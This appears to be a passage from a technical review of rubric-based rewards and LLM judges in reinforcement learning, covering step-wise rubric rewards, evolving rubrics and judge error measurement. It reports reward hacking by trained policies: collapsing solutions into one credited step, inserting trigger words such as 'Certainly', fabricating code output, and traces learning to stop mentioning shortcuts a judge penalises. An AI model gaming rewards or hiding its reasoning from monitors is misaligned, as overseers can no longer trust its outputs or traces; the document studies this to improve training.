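Even if every verdict is right, a single reward per rollout reinforces or discourages all its steps alike. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, estimated how often this reinforces a bad step or discourages a good one. They sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, and had a language model check each step. In solutions with a correct final answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong answer, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were correct. Some of these errors cancel out in training, because a correct step that appears in both good and bad rollouts is reinforced in some and discouraged in others, but with eight rollouts per problem this averaging is rough.

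Xie and colleagues also object that a total score doesn't show which criteria a rollout met or where it met them. They say it can also reward visible effort, such as checking a result repeatedly, whether or not the checking helps.

Their method prompts the policy to divide its solution into numbered steps. For each criterion, the judge returns a verdict and the number of the most relevant step. Criteria come in three types. Meeting a "suggest" criterion, which describes a normal part of the solution, earns a share of 0.8. Meeting a "bonus" criterion, which describes an especially good idea, earns a share of 1.0. Falling into a "pitfall" subtracts a share of 1.0. The size of each share depends on how many criteria of that type the rubric has.

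One of their problems gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The rubric has three "suggest" criteria: multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and conclude that the answer is 10. Its only pitfall is a wrong expansion, such as one that loses the 2. Suppose a rollout multiplies correctly in step 1 but drops the 2 in step 2. Step 1 receives 0.8/3, or about +0.27, and step 2 receives −1.0. If the whole response received one score, the correct multiplication would have the same advantage as the mistake.

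The next stage compares each step's reward with the rewards for the step of the same number in the other rollouts. If d_{k,i} is the reward for step k of rollout i, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation for step k across the group, every token t in that step has the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i^{(t)} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage, computed from accuracy and a small format reward. The second applies only to the tokens of step k. The two terms are normalised separately, so errors in the rubric verdicts cannot shift the outcome advantages of other rollouts, unlike in the earlier example, where false credit for D shifted B's advantage.

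Xie and colleagues claim that this stops any rollout from inflating its overall advantage by exploiting the rubric. That claim is too strong, because a false credit still raises the advantage of every token in its step. The method confines the effect to steps with the same number. Separate normalisation also contributed little to the results. The full method averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, and a variant that merged the outcome and rubric rewards before assigning them to steps averaged 72.1%.

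Removing the comparison of steps across rollouts hurt far more, lowering the average to 56.8%. Criteria that every rollout met no longer cancelled out, so they kept adding a positive advantage, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step that received all the credit.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 23.3% |
| Outcome reward only (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | 67.3% | 41.4% |
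| One rubric score per response | 69.0% | 43.2% |
| Rubric rewards for each step | 72.5% | 49.1% |

The last two policies trained with the same rubrics, judge and problems, so comparing them is a fair test of attaching verdicts to steps. With a 32-billion-parameter policy, doing so raised the average from 73.1% to 75.8%. The gains were largest where solutions were long. On a set of olympiad problems, the step-wise method led by 13.4 percentage points on the 20% of problems where the untrained model's responses were longest, and by 0.7 points on the 20% where they were shortest. In code generation, it beat the single rubric score on all four benchmarks, but by at most 1.5 points.

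The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker. On AIME 2025, the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, but the samples were small (10 of 29 solutions and 14 of 30). Xie and colleagues also report that 48.1% of solutions looped, meaning they kept repeating or revising earlier work, after training with a single rubric score, compared with 26.5% after training with step-wise rewards. They say the single score taught the policy to loop, but the untrained model looped in 56.8% of solutions by the same definition. Self-correction phrases such as "wait" did rise sharply with the single score, from 0.9 to 25.4 per solution. However, Xie and colleagues do not report this count for the policy trained on outcomes alone, so reinforcement learning in general may have caused part of the increase.

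The method also makes the judge's task harder, because the judge has to locate each criterion in the rollout as well as decide whether the rollout meets it. When the judge and human annotators both named a specific step, they agreed in 80.7% of cases. Matching steps by number can also compare different pieces of work, since one rollout may set up the equations in step 1 and solve them in step 2, while another does both in step 1. Xie and colleagues have not tested the method on the long, unstructured traces without numbered steps that many reasoning models write.

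### Whether the judge should see the reasoning

In all the aggregation methods above, the judge can assess only the text it receives. A developer can show it the whole rollout or only the final answer, which leaves out the reasoning trace but may include an explanation written for the user.

A judge has to see the trace to supervise the reasoning. Without it, the judge could not have noticed the misread magnets or a miracle step that the final answer leaves out. Yu and colleagues give their judge the trace, the final answer and a note on whether that answer is correct. They tell the judge that a correct rollout may have guessed and deserve a low score, while a wrong one may still describe the recording accurately. Even with this sensible instruction, a judge that is told the outcome may be more lenient with traces that ended well. The rubric reward would then partly repeat the outcome reward.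 A simple way to test for this would be to withhold the note on correctness.

The drawback is that training on the trace changes what the policy writes there. Suppose a policy sometimes takes a shortcut and mentions it in the trace, and the judge marks those rollouts down. The policy can recover the lost reward by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. A judge that relies on the trace can't distinguish the two changes, so the update can reinforce either. After this training, a trace that mentions no shortcut is weaker evidence that the policy did not take one.

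A milder version of the problem arises without any misconduct. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, an uncle does a bad impression of Superman and mistakes his nephew's correction for praise. The policy trained on outcomes alone gives a wrong one-line answer, while the one trained with rubrics follows the conversation and answers correctly, in a trace that begins "On careful listening". The recording can be used to check the trace's account of the dialogue, but not its claim of careful listening. If a judge favours such phrases, training will make them more common whether or not the policy uses the audio more carefully.

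Some developers keep the reasoning trace out of the reward, which removes the direct incentive to write traces that please a judge. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. The judge's verdicts still influence the trace indirectly, because in standard GRPO the trace's tokens receive the same advantage as the answer that follows, and the same parameters produce both. A habit learned in the answers can therefore spread to the traces.

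Whether the judge should score the reasoning trace depends on what the developer needs the trace for. If people or monitoring systems will read it to find out what the model is doing, there is a good case for leaving it unscored and requiring the model to justify its final answer in a form the judge can assess. For a proof or a treatment plan, that justification is most of what the user needs. If the trace is itself the product, as in a worked solution for a student, the judge should see it, but nobody should then treat a clean trace as independent evidence of how the model reached its answer.

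## Updating the rubric as the model improves

A rubric written before training has less and less effect on the policy, even if every criterion is sound. As the policy improves, more of its rollouts meet the same criteria, and GRPO learns only from differences between rollouts' scores. Several research groups therefore have a model write new criteria during training, based on the policy's current outputs.

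### Why a fixed rubric stops teaching

A criterion is saturated when every rollout in a group meets it or none does, so it has no effect on the advantage. Saturation happens gradually. If each rollout meets a criterion with probability q, all eight rollouts in a group receive the same verdict with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸, which is less than 1% when q is 0.5, 43% when q is 0.9, and 92% when q is 0.99. The probability is also 92% when q is 0.01, so a criterion that the policy rarely meets is equally uninformative.

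When developers add the rubric reward to an outcome reward, saturation also gives the rubric less influence than its nominal weight suggests. If criteria with 60% of the weight have saturated, the rubric scores in a group can differ by at most 0.4. Since the saturated criteria don't contribute to these differences, deleting them helps only if developers give their weight to other criteria or write new ones.

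### The AudioRubrics loop

AudioRubrics, the method behind the audio experiments that Yu and colleagues published in August 2026, does both. The policy, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, samples eight rollouts per prompt. The 40,176 training questions come from AVQA, a dataset about videos, from which the researchers kept only the sound. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as both rubric generator and judge, the loop has six steps:

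1. Before training, Gemini receives the raw recording, the question and the correct answer, and writes five weighted criteria. They cover evidence in the recording, ruling out wrong options, clarity, focus and audio-specific technique. Each must refer to a sound in the recording or to a particular wrong option.
2. When the question comes up in training, Gemini compares the eight rollouts and proposes up to three new criteria that separate better reasoning from worse. The initial criteria describe only merits, but the new ones can also describe faults, such as mentioning a sound that isn't there.
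3. In the same call, Gemini judges every rollout on every criterion, old and new. This can mean 64 verdicts at once.
4. A program removes each criterion with zero variance, meaning that its verdicts are identical across the group. It ranks the others by standard deviation and keeps at most five.
5. In a second call, Gemini hears the recording again and gives the remaining criteria new weights that add up to 1. It does not see the rollouts this time.
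6. The remaining criteria become the starting rubric for the next time the question comes up.

If no criterion survives, every rollout receives a rubric reward of 0.5, which cancels out of the advantage.

One of Yu and colleagues' questions is about a recording of footsteps in dry vegetation, with faint birdsong. The options are "aquatic", "at sea", "field" and "woods", and the correct answer is "field". The table below applies their criteria and final weights to four hypothetical rollouts and adds a hypothetical criterion about the bird's species.

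| Criterion | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the footsteps as the main evidence (initial) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Rules out both water options (initial) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Reasons clearly (initial) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Removed |
| Stays focused (initial) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Removed |
| Uses correct audio terms (initial) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Removed |
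| Cites sounds that distinguish a field from woods (new) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Cites background sounds such as birdsong (new) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Names the bird's species (new) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Removed |

Under the initial rubric, A and B meet all five criteria, so they tie whatever the weights. Under the updated rubric, the four rollouts score 0.85, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.15. A now scores highest because it is the only one that distinguishes a field from woods, which is the hard part of the question.

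The filter can also keep criteria whose variance comes from the judge's mistakes. If a judge gets 5% of its verdicts wrong at random, the filter will keep about a third of the criteria that all eight rollouts really meet. It will almost always keep a criterion so vague that the verdicts are close to random, and such a criterion will often rank near the top, since the standard deviation is highest when half the rollouts pass. Judging the same rollouts twice and dropping criteria whose verdicts change would catch many of these cases, but would require more judge calls.

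### What evolving criteria added

Yu and colleagues trained policies with and without the evolving step. None of these runs used their length penalty.

| Training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with outcome reward only | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| With static rubrics | 76.2% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| With evolving rubrics | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |

Static rubrics raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, adding 139 correct answers across 7,000 questions. Letting the rubrics evolve added ten more correct answers on MMAU and ten on MMAR, a gain of one percentage point on each. It slightly lowered accuracy on MMSU, with eleven fewer correct answers, so the net gain was nine. Yu and colleagues conclude that every component contributes a meaningful gain, but these results are weak evidence that the evolving step does.

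The small gain may not come from better criteria. Reweighting gives the weight of saturated criteria to the others, so the rubric had more influence in the evolving run. The judge may also have had different information in the two runs. In the evolving loop, Gemini judges all eight rollouts side by side, each with the note on correctness mentioned earlier. Yu and colleagues also publish a prompt for judging one response at a time, without that note, and they may have used it for the static run.

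They also tracked the share of criteria in use that were newly written, which rose from about 35% to 60% during training. Three new criteria among eight candidates make up 37.5%, so at the start the filter kept new criteria about as often as old ones. The final 60% is the share you would get if the filter kept all three new criteria in a rubric of five. This is good evidence that the initial criteria lost their power to separate rollouts. It doesn't show that the new ones measured reasoning better, because Gemini wrote them to separate the same rollouts the program then tested them on.

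The carry-over between visits to the same question probably had little effect. Yu and colleagues trained for 400 steps with a batch size of 8. If that means eight questions per step, training covered 3,200 questions, about 8% of the dataset, and few or none came up twice. In that case, the experiment tested a single revision of each rubric, not criteria that grow harder over many visits.

### Criteria from pairs of responses

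*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts from human-written rubrics and adds criteria at every training step. The method forms eight pairs of responses for each prompt. Each pair has one response from the current policy and one from either the original model or the previous step's policy. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences between the paired responses that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Another call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight criteria. GPT-4.1-mini then judges the rollouts on the human and new criteria together. The method has no variance filter, and in the published algorithm the new criteria apply only to the current step.

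They motivate the method with a bound on the error in the update. Let g_U be the gradient (the direction of the update) under the true reward, g_R the gradient under the current rubric, and w_I the weights of the criteria that the rubric lacks. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Each missing criterion that the method finds reduces the last factor, which is the total weight of the criteria still missing. But the derivation assumes that the judge's verdicts are right and that every criterion belongs in the rubric, so the bound leaves out the error that a false criterion adds.

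One of their examples shows how that could happen. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives credit for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues treat as a merit that the rubric overlooks. However, sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on this difference would reward a false statement. They make such mistakes more likely by instructing o3-mini to base criteria on the two responses and not on its own knowledge.

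They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts for the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard columns below and on science prompts for the GPQA-Diamond column. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates judged by a language model.

| Criteria during training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
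| Human rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Human rubric and criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Human rubric and criteria from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Criteria drawn from pairs of responses improved on the human rubric alone in every column, while criteria drawn from single responses helped on AlpacaEval and hurt elsewhere. The last row compares the current policy with the policy from the previous step. Comparing it with the original model gave similar results, which suggests that the useful information comes from contrasting two responses and has little to do with how the policy has changed since training began.

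The gain of 8.6 points on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 after adjustment for length, so much of it probably came from longer answers. The new criteria may have encouraged longer answers. For example, when a prompt asked for an economical chemical synthesis and its hazards, o3-mini added criteria about monitoring the reaction, purifying the product and scaling up production. The results on held-out prompts with only human criteria are more reassuring. Scores rose from 61.0% to 63.2% on general prompts and from 39.2% to 41.5% on science prompts, though GPT-4.1-mini was the judge both here and in training.

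### Criteria from search results

A rubric for a research report may need facts that neither the policy nor the rubric generator knows. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to search the web and write long answers with citations. For most prompts, GPT-4.1 wrote the initial criteria after a web search on the question. At each training step, it then read all the rollouts, including the pages they found, and wrote further criteria. These could reward a relevant fact that only some rollouts discovered, or penalise behaviour such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate.

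As in AudioRubrics, a program discards new criteria with zero variance and keeps those with the highest standard deviation. But the initial criteria stay in use throughout training. This is sensible because a saturated criterion can become useful again. For example, if the policy starts to omit a safety warning that it used to include, a criterion for the warning will again distinguish between rollouts. Keeping the criterion only adds judging time.

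DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it. Training also included separate rewards for format, searching and citations, so this 11.7-point gain does not show how much the evolving criteria contributed. The largest gain, 16 points, was on a benchmark that scores citations among other things. Of the three methods, only online elicitation clearly outperformed a fixed rubric in a direct comparison, and length accounts for part of its advantage.

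### The costs of a moving rubric

All three methods call a strong model at every training step. AudioRubrics makes two Gemini calls per group, each with the recording attached. Online elicitation makes eight comparison calls and one merging call per prompt, in addition to the judging. Over three passes through its 3,364 training prompts, this adds about 90,000 calls.

Changing the rubric also makes rewards from different training steps impossible to compare. In AudioRubrics, the filter keeps only criteria on which between one and seven of the eight rollouts do well. The group's mean rubric reward must therefore lie between 0.125 and 0.875, however good the policy becomes. The reward may stay flat while the policy improves against harder criteria, or rise because the new criteria are easier. To measure progress, developers need held-out prompts with a fixed rubric and judge, as Rezaei and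 colleagues used. They should also save each version of the training rubric so that they can score old and new rollouts by the same criteria.

Finally, updating the rubric makes the policy depend more on the rubric generator. People can review a fixed rubric before training, but new criteria affect the reward as soon as the generator writes them. In AudioRubrics, Gemini also judges and weights its own criteria, so if it mishears a recording, it may write a false criterion and then apply it consistently. With a weaker model in both roles, the policy was less accurate than one trained with outcome rewards alone.

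Even plainly irrelevant criteria can go unnoticed. A figure by Rezaei and colleagues pairs a chemistry prompt about synthesising a cyclohexane compound with criteria about a protein that protects neurons. This may be only a mistake in the figure, but nobody reads most of the criteria that such a loop produces. Developers can at least log all the criteria and regularly read a sample.

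## Measuring a judge's errors before training

A judge has to apply the criteria to every rollout, usually with nobody checking its verdicts. Before training, developers can measure how reliable the judge is by comparing its verdicts with those of a reference panel, a group of stronger judges that is never used to give reward.

### The test

Mahmoud and colleagues used such a test to choose the judges for their experiments. It has four steps:

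1. Take prompts and rubrics from the training set and sample answers from the untrained policy. They used 1,000 prompts in medicine and 1,000 in science, with answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.
2. Have the candidate judge and the panel grade the same answers on the same criteria with the same instructions. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.
3. Take the panel's majority verdict on each criterion as the reference.
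4. Count false credits and false refusals separately. A false refusal is a criterion that the judge marks as not met and the panel accepts.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False credits, medicine | False credits, science | False refusals, medicine | False refusals, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
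| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The three figures for each field add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the errors are shares of all verdicts. On a science rubric with 20 criteria, GPT-4o-mini therefore gives about four false credits per answer on average, and GPT-OSS-120B gives about one.

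Size is a poor guide to a judge's reliability, since the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model did far better than the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Agreement with the panel is not a sufficient measure of reliability either. In medicine, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B but gave 50% more false credits.

A smaller test of 1,000 verdicts can also be informative. If the verdicts were independent, a measured false-credit share of 5% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The real margin is wider because a judge's errors on the same answer tend to be correlated.

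Running the judge several times on the same answers also helps measure how much of its error is random. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automated rubric writing, ran GPT-5 mini eight times, and the runs agreed on 97.2% of criteria. Random noise is therefore unlikely to cause most of the errors, but a judge can still make the same mistake in every run.

The errors a judge makes on the untrained policy's answers may differ from those it makes later in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. In another, judges often approved answers that were only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. The average false-positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Developers should therefore also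 test the judge on some answers from a stronger model and some that are empty or meaningless.

### Correcting for chance agreement

A judge can agree with the panel on most verdicts and still be useless for training. The untrained policy received a reward of about 0.30 from the panel in science, so suppose 30% of the criteria were met. A judge that marked every criterion as not met would then agree with the panel on 70% of verdicts, a higher rate than Qwen3-30B-A3B's. But it would give every rollout the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing.

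Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each marks criteria as met:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can make a large difference. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge and a human reviewer agreed on 89.5% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.69. Two human reviewers agreed on 94.5%, with a kappa of 0.82.

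Another measure, Youden's J, is more closely tied to training. It is the share of met criteria the judge credits minus the share of unmet criteria it credits. If 30% of the science criteria were met, GPT-4o-mini credited about 85% of those and 28% of the rest, so its J is 0.57. On the same assumption, J is 0.84 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.51 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0 for the judge that gives no credit. About 44% of GPT-4o-mini's credits would be false, compared with 17% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

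Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 and a judge that makes mistakes at random. The gap between the average advantages of good and bad rollouts is then

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{good}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{bad}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, good rollouts become more common and the mistakes only slow this down. If J is negative, bad rollouts take over. Training runs on Python problems with artificial errors changed direction at J = 0, as the model predicts. By this standard, every judge in the table could train a policy successfully. But the model assumes that the policy cannot learn which answers the judge gets wrong.

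### Why false credits do more harm

Real judges' mistakes follow patterns, and training can reinforce answers that fit those patterns. Suppose a judge overlooks explanations in tables. The policy can recover the lost reward by moving the explanation into a paragraph, which doesn't make the answer worse. Now suppose the judge accepts any mention of "overcorrection" as an explanation of why a partial dose comes first. Mentioning the word is easier than explaining the danger and gets the same reward, so the policy will probably learn to mention it without explaining the danger.

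*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error on sums with decimals by adding one flaw at a time to an exact checker. One flawed checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost every correct answer. A small Qwen model trained against this checker learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic still improved, but later than usual.

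Gupta and Joshi found that crediting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word and stopped improving too early, finishing at 64.3% accuracy. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the code's output, and it finished at 0.6%. With the exact checker, it finished at 85.6%.

The rate of false credits before training did not predict these results. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer gave fewer false credits at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policy trained with it ended up worse. In tests with many trigger phrases, the outcome depended mainly on how often the untrained model used the phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Developers can estimate both from their test sample. For example,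 if false credits often go to answers with a long list of warnings, developers can measure how common such lists are and check how the panel scores the answers that contain them.

These experiments used deliberately simple flaws and a single reward for the whole answer. In a rubric with 20 criteria, a flaw that affects one criterion can change the reward by at most that criterion's weight. False refusals also do harm, because a judge that rejects every answer on some topic gives the policy nothing to learn from there. But false credits seem to do more harm, even when they are random. In the Python experiments by Rad and colleagues, the score was 20.8 without errors. With J at 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report 16.0 when most errors were false refusals and 14.6 when most were false credits.

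### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 false credits, cases in which GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B credited a policy in training with meeting a criterion that all three panel members had rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judge's explanation and wrote one sentence on why the judge had been wrong. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories. The examples below are hypothetical.

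| Kind of false credit | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Recommends metformin and a kidney function test before starting it | Recommends metformin |
| The judge treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | States that the patient must not drive after the seizure | Tells the patient to be careful for a few weeks |
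| The judge accepts a loose match of topic or concept | 29.4% | States that the vaccine contains no live virus | Says that the vaccine is safe for most adults |

Nearly all the compound cases (32.9% of the total) were like the metformin example, where the criterion requires two things and the answer contains only one. The judges already had instructions to mark a criterion as met only if the answer met every part of it, so repeating this is unlikely to help much. Splitting such criteria in two when writing the rubric looks like a better remedy. Unstated content also includes cases where the answer makes a recommendation but omits the reason that the criterion requires. With rubrics about reasoning, the judge may fill in a missing step itself and then reward the policy for it.

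GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these mistakes reflect limits of rubric checking in general rather than of one model. Their method may have contributed to the similarity, because they told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each failure and never to mention the subject matter. If a judge accepted the wrong drug because it lacked the knowledge to tell two drugs apart, the case would probably count as a loose match. The classification therefore can't show how many false credits come from missing knowledge, where weak and strong judges might differ most.

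### How good the reference is

All these figures depend on the assumption that the panel is correct. To check it, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives a verdict with how often it gives that verdict when it should. A judge that always answers "not met" therefore scores badly.

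| Grader | Macro-F1, medicine | Macro-F1, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

By this standard, GPT-OSS-120B is as good as the panel, so the panel was probably wrong on some of the 8% of verdicts where they disagreed. GPT-4o-mini is clearly worse, but by less than you would expect from its agreement figures. The comparison is approximate because the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models using different rubrics.

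Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. High agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because judges can make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. A larger panel may therefore add little, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found diminishing returns from majority voting.

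How closely judges agree with humans depends on the task. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their panel's agreement with human graders falls within the range of agreement between human graders. But in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for long research reports, judges reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 against human graders, at least 12 points below the best agreement between humans.

Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found three judges stricter than human experts, whereas the judge in *BLUEX v2* was more lenient than the human reviewers. Developers should have experts grade at least a few hundred of their own criteria, including many on which the judge and the panel disagree.

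### Whether agreement predicts usefulness

A judge that agrees more with the reference verdicts does not always train a better policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two policies with fewer than 2 billion parameters, using either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They varied how the judge gave its verdicts and measured its accuracy against a panel of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on two medical and two science test sets.

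In one experiment, the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings lowered the judge's accuracy in all four settings, yet the policy scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. With the smaller judge, ratings raised the judge's accuracy in three of four settings, but the policy scored higher in only three of eight comparisons.

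Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of ratings to finer distinctions, which leave fewer rollouts tied and so let more groups produce a useful update. However, four of the seven gains with GPT-OSS-20B were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The accuracy figures for ratings and true/false verdicts are also not strictly comparable, because a rating off by one point still counts as 90% correct, while a verdict is either right or wrong.

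Policies also usually did better when the judge gave its verdict before explaining it. This order gave the highest or joint highest score in 12 of 16 comparisons with explaining first or not explaining at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict.

Whether the judge gave its explanation or its verdict first made as much difference as using a better judge. When the explanation came first, policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B outscored those trained with the 3-billion-parameter judge on seven of eight tests. When the verdict came first, they outscored them on only three and tied on one. Developers should therefore test a judge with the exact prompt and output format they will use in training.

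Grading all the criteria in one call uses less compute, but it usually lowered both accuracy and the policy's score. It also made the small judge more lenient, especially towards criteria near the beginning and middle of the rubric. With that judge and one of the policies, the share of science groups in which every rollout received the same reward rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. Developers should measure this share as well as agreement.

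Large differences in accuracy are probably still informative. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. Those judges compared answers with a reference answer, so the thresholds may not apply to rubrics. It makes sense to use the test to rule out judges that give many false credits, then compare the rest in short training runs and have the panel grade the resulting policies.

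## What changes in the trained model when the judge changes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared policies trained against reward models of different sizes. It found that a policy's score from the reward model used in training can keep rising after its score from a fixed "gold-standard" model has begun to fall. Four studies in 2026 made similar comparisons with language models as judges. In all four, the choice of judge changed the policy, but the judge that appeared stronger did not always produce the better policy.

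### A weaker judge for audio

Yu and colleagues repeated their audio training with OpenAI's GPT-audio-1.5 replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro as both rubric generator and judge. The table compares the accuracy of the resulting policies with that of the two judges on the same tests.

| Model | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-audio-1.5 itself | 74.9% | 72.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro itself | 77.6% | 77.5% | 82.6% |
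| Policy before training | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Policy, outcome reward only | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| Policy, GPT-audio-1.5 as generator and judge | 75.2% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro as generator and judge | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

The figures for the policy trained with GPT-audio-1.5 come from a bar chart and are less certain than the others. If they are right, training with the weaker model lowered the policy's scores by 2.8 points on MMAU, 4.5 on MMAR and 4.3 on MMSU, at least as much as the rubrics and the length penalty had added. Yu and colleagues describe the result as worse than training with outcome rewards alone, which matches the figures on two of the three tests. The shortfall is 9 questions out of 1,000 on MMAR, which could easily be chance, and 78 out of 5,000 on MMSU, which is less likely to be.

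Accuracy during training followed the same order. The two runs were briefly equal, then the Gemini run pulled ahead and the GPT-audio-1.5 run levelled off at a lower value. A rule checks this accuracy, so a lenient judge could not have inflated it.

A judge can do harm even when it is at least as accurate as the policy. GPT-audio-1.5 was about as accurate as the outcome-trained policy on MMAU and MMSU, and almost ten points more accurate on MMAR, but it still failed to improve the policy's reasoning about recordings.

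GPT-audio-1.5 also has some weaknesses that the averages don't show. On MMSU's perception questions it scored 54.8%, well above the untrained policy's 42.5%, but on the reasoning questions it scored 72.5%, below the policy's 79.8%. On perception questions about emotion, speaker traits and similar features of a voice, it scored 29.1%, compared with 39.4% for the untrained policy. A judge that identifies these features less accurately than the policy can't reliably check a trace that describes them.

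Poor audio perception may not be the main explanation, though, because the training recordings were video soundtracks, in which everyday sounds probably mattered more than voices. GPT-audio-1.5 was slightly more accurate than Gemini on MMAU's questions about sounds (78.1% against 76.0%) but less accurate on MMAR's (63.6% against 70.9%).

Yu and colleagues gave the rubric a weight of 0.5. At that weight, ignoring any effect of length, the judge's mistakes could not give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. But they could still reinforce worse reasoning in groups where the answers were all correct or all wrong.

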